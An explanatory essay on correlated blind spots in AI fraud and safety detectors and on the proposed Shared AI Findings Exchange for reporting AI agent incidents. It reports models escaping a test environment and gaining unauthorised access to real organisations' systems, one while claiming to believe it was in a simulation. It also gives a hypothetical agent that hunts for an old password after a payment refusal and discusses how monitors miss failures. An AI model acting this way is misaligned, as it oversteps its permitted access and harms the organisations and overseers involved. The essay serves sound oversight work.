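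Shared errors can also hurt honest people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. But if one fraud check wrongly flags an honest supplier's invoices, most of the others may flag them too, and the supplier would then have trouble getting paid by anyone.

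### Private detectors with a common ancestor

Ten private detectors may therefore differ much less than one would expect. A vendor can start from a widely available model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, train it further on invoices and sell the result as its own. If five vendors do this, their products may all inherit the same weakness. Vendors that start from different models may still train them on the same public collections of fraudulent emails. No study cited here has measured how large this problem is for commercial safety components, but the evidence on language models makes it a reasonable worry.

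Secrecy makes it harder for buyers to notice shared blind spots. A company that pays for two fraud checks would want to know if both were built on the same base model, and the vendors could disclose this without revealing their weights or training data. The company would also want to know if either check shares a base model with the agent it monitors. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A check built on the same model as the agent might approve the agent's mistakes for the same reason.

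A testing body could measure the overlap directly by giving every product the same hidden cases and publishing how many cases each pair of products both missed. Suppose two checks each miss 30 of 300 frauds. If their misses are independent, they should have about 3 in common, and if the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, about 16 or 17. That difference is large enough to see in a single test, and publishing it wouldn't disclose how either product works. The method becomes impractical for very reliable products. If two independent products each miss one fraud in 1,000, they would both miss the same fraud only once in a million. Butler and Finelli raised this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which argues that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when software has to be extremely reliable.

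Companies can probably get more variety by choosing checks that use different evidence. A language model that reads the supplier's email and a simple rule that compares the account number with past payments are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Ferrando's two monitors used different evidence, and each caught unsafe actions that the other missed.

### Vendors that learn alone

Keeping detectors private has a cost even if they are all different. Suppose a new kind of fraudulent invoice appears, each one costs a customer $4,800, and a vendor needs five examples to train its detector to catch them. Ten vendors that share nothing need 50 examples between them, which cost their customers $240,000. If the vendors pooled their examples immediately, they would need only five, at a cost of $24,000. A single shared detector would pool examples automatically, so vendors with private detectors need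 some other way to learn from one another.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It then urged other AI developers to conduct similar reviews.

Sharing examples also makes detectors more alike, because vendors train on the same cases and may all neglect the kinds of fraud that nobody reports. Sharing is usually still worthwhile. Suppose it halves each detector's miss rate from 10% to 5% but doubles the correlation between their misses from 0.3 to 0.6. A company with one detector then misses half as many frauds as before, while the share missed by both detectors at a company with two falls only slightly, from 3.7% to 3.1%.

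### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The main proposal for sharing such lessons is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develops open security tools for AI. The alliance began on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen founding members and had more than 120 when it proposed SAFE a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on it.

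Members could include AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers". Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
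- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. An incident would count even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. This clause matters because Anthropic found that one of its models had repeatedly stated this belief while acting against real systems, despite clear evidence that they were real.

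The $4,800 invoice probably wouldn't qualify. If a fraudster tricked the agent into paying it, the company would lose money, but the agent wouldn't have broken into anything. The incident would be reportable if the payment system refused the transfer and the agent then found an old password and logged in to the supplier's own system to look for another way to pay. If the deadlines ran from Monday 2 November, they would fall on these dates.

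| Deadline in the draft | What the member does | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisation affected, here the supplier | 2 November |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of any credible exposure of their data | 5 November |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial report in confidence | 6 November |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 2 December |
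| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs | 31 January |

The public report is the least certain of these steps. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which could excuse a long delay.

The member would also have to preserve evidence. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) mentions prompts, tool calls, logs, identities, approvals, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Signed receipts would supply much of this evidence. But AARM receipts can omit the scoring model's version, so a company that follows AARM might be unable to tell SAFE which version of its fraud check failed.

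SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and turn them into recommendations. For unintended access to real systems, the draft's suggestions include blocking an agent's unapproved network connections and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. SAFE could also publish tests, detection rules and policies that software can read. A test or rule in a common format is much more useful than a written report, because a company can run it against its own product the same day.

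SAFE is still a draft. The Linux Foundation took over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance on 2 September, and that month the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that the company had joined the alliance, but didn't describe SAFE as in operation.

The larger difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, have not joined, and neither have Google and Meta. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports an NVIDIA executive's statement that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, but a hundred more software firms wouldn't make up for the missing developers. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali news report,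 cites a report in The Information that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own standards body, which may start work by early 2027. If the two groups don't share findings, each will miss incidents that the other knows about.

### Lessons from pilots and cybersecurity teams

SAFE's designers modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, and a pilot who reports promptly gets limited immunity for an accidental violation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting himself after he misunderstood an instruction and entered controlled airspace he had been told to avoid. He points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because the participating companies would build and run SAFE themselves. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public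 by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the reporting company can review.

SAFE also offers no immunity. TinyFish, a website that has published commentary on the draft, warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence that members preserve. A reader of Accascina's article says that air traffic controllers can often see a pilot's mistake without a report, whereas the public may not know about an AI incident until the developer discloses it. An AI company therefore has less to gain from reporting than a pilot does, and possibly more to lose. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against the proposal, but companies will probably be less enthusiastic once they have embarrassing incidents to report.

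The alliance is counting on the habits of cybersecurity teams, which have exchanged information about attacks for decades. American financial firms set up a centre to share this information in 1999, and many other industries have since done the same. Teams can describe threats in STIX, a public format, and add colour labels that show how widely recipients may share the information. They typically share items such as a web address used by an attacker or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Recipients can load these into any compatible product without learning how the sender detected the attack, so public formats and private detectors already work together in cybersecurity. A 2015 US law also limited companies' liability for sharing.

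Failures by AI agents are harder to describe in this way. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no signature to match and no patch to issue. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. The accounts department could easily share a fraudster's bank account number through the older kind of exchange, but would find it harder to share an agent's habit of looking for other passwords after a refusal.

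### What to share without giving away the detector

A vendor can share quite a lot about the fraud it missed without explaining how its scoring model works.

| What the vendor shares | Example | What it reveals about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier | The fraudster's bank account number | Almost nothing |
| A pattern | The agent created the supplier's record from the same email as the bill | That the vendor now knows about this pattern |
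| A failed control | The check timed out and the payment went through | A fault in the set-up, but nothing about the scoring model |
| A test case | A fictional session with the same sequence of events | A blind spot, until the vendor repairs it |
| Scores and signals | The invoice scored 0.31 because the supplier's website looked genuine | A great deal |

The first four would be enough for most purposes. Another vendor doesn't need to know that the invoice scored 0.31, because its own product uses a different scale. Sharing such technical details is also much safer under competition law than sharing prices or product plans.

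Test cases are probably the most useful item to share, since every vendor can run them. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that Microsoft is releasing tools that turn findings from incidents into repeatable checks. If a vendor shares a case before repairing its detector, a leak would show attackers how to get past it, but if it waits 60 days for the repair, other vendors' customers stay exposed to the same fraud in the meantime. A confidential report after four business days, with publication later, is a sensible compromise.

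Shared cases also stop being useful as hidden test questions, because vendors will train on them. If the exchange collects 300 new frauds, it could release 200 to vendors and give 100 to an independent tester. Vendors would learn a little less, but buyers could find out whether the detectors recognise this kind of fraud in general or only the examples they were trained on.

### When the exchange itself fails

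An exchange that works well will hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses in many companies' systems, which attackers would want. If 120 members had access to the reports and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 70% (1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70). Members should therefore keep the detailed evidence themselves and send only what the analysis needs, with passwords and customers' names removed. The exchange could then show other members the resulting tests and recommendations instead of the reports.

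Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. A pilot's report is hard to trace because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and a specialist in construction invoices may have two competitors. Anyone in the business could guess who had reported a failure. Combining several incidents into one published pattern would help, though the exchange would have to wait for enough incidents before publishing.

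False or careless contributions are a risk too. A fraudster might submit invented cases to train detectors to flag an honest supplier. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC quoted by SiliconANGLE, asks how anyone will validate what contributors send to the alliance's open-source projects. The same question applies to detection rules. If SAFE published a faulty rule and 120 companies loaded it automatically, they could all start blocking honest payments at once, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed its customers' computers in 2024. Each company can guard against this by running a new rule in audit mode on its own payments for a few days before letting it block anything.
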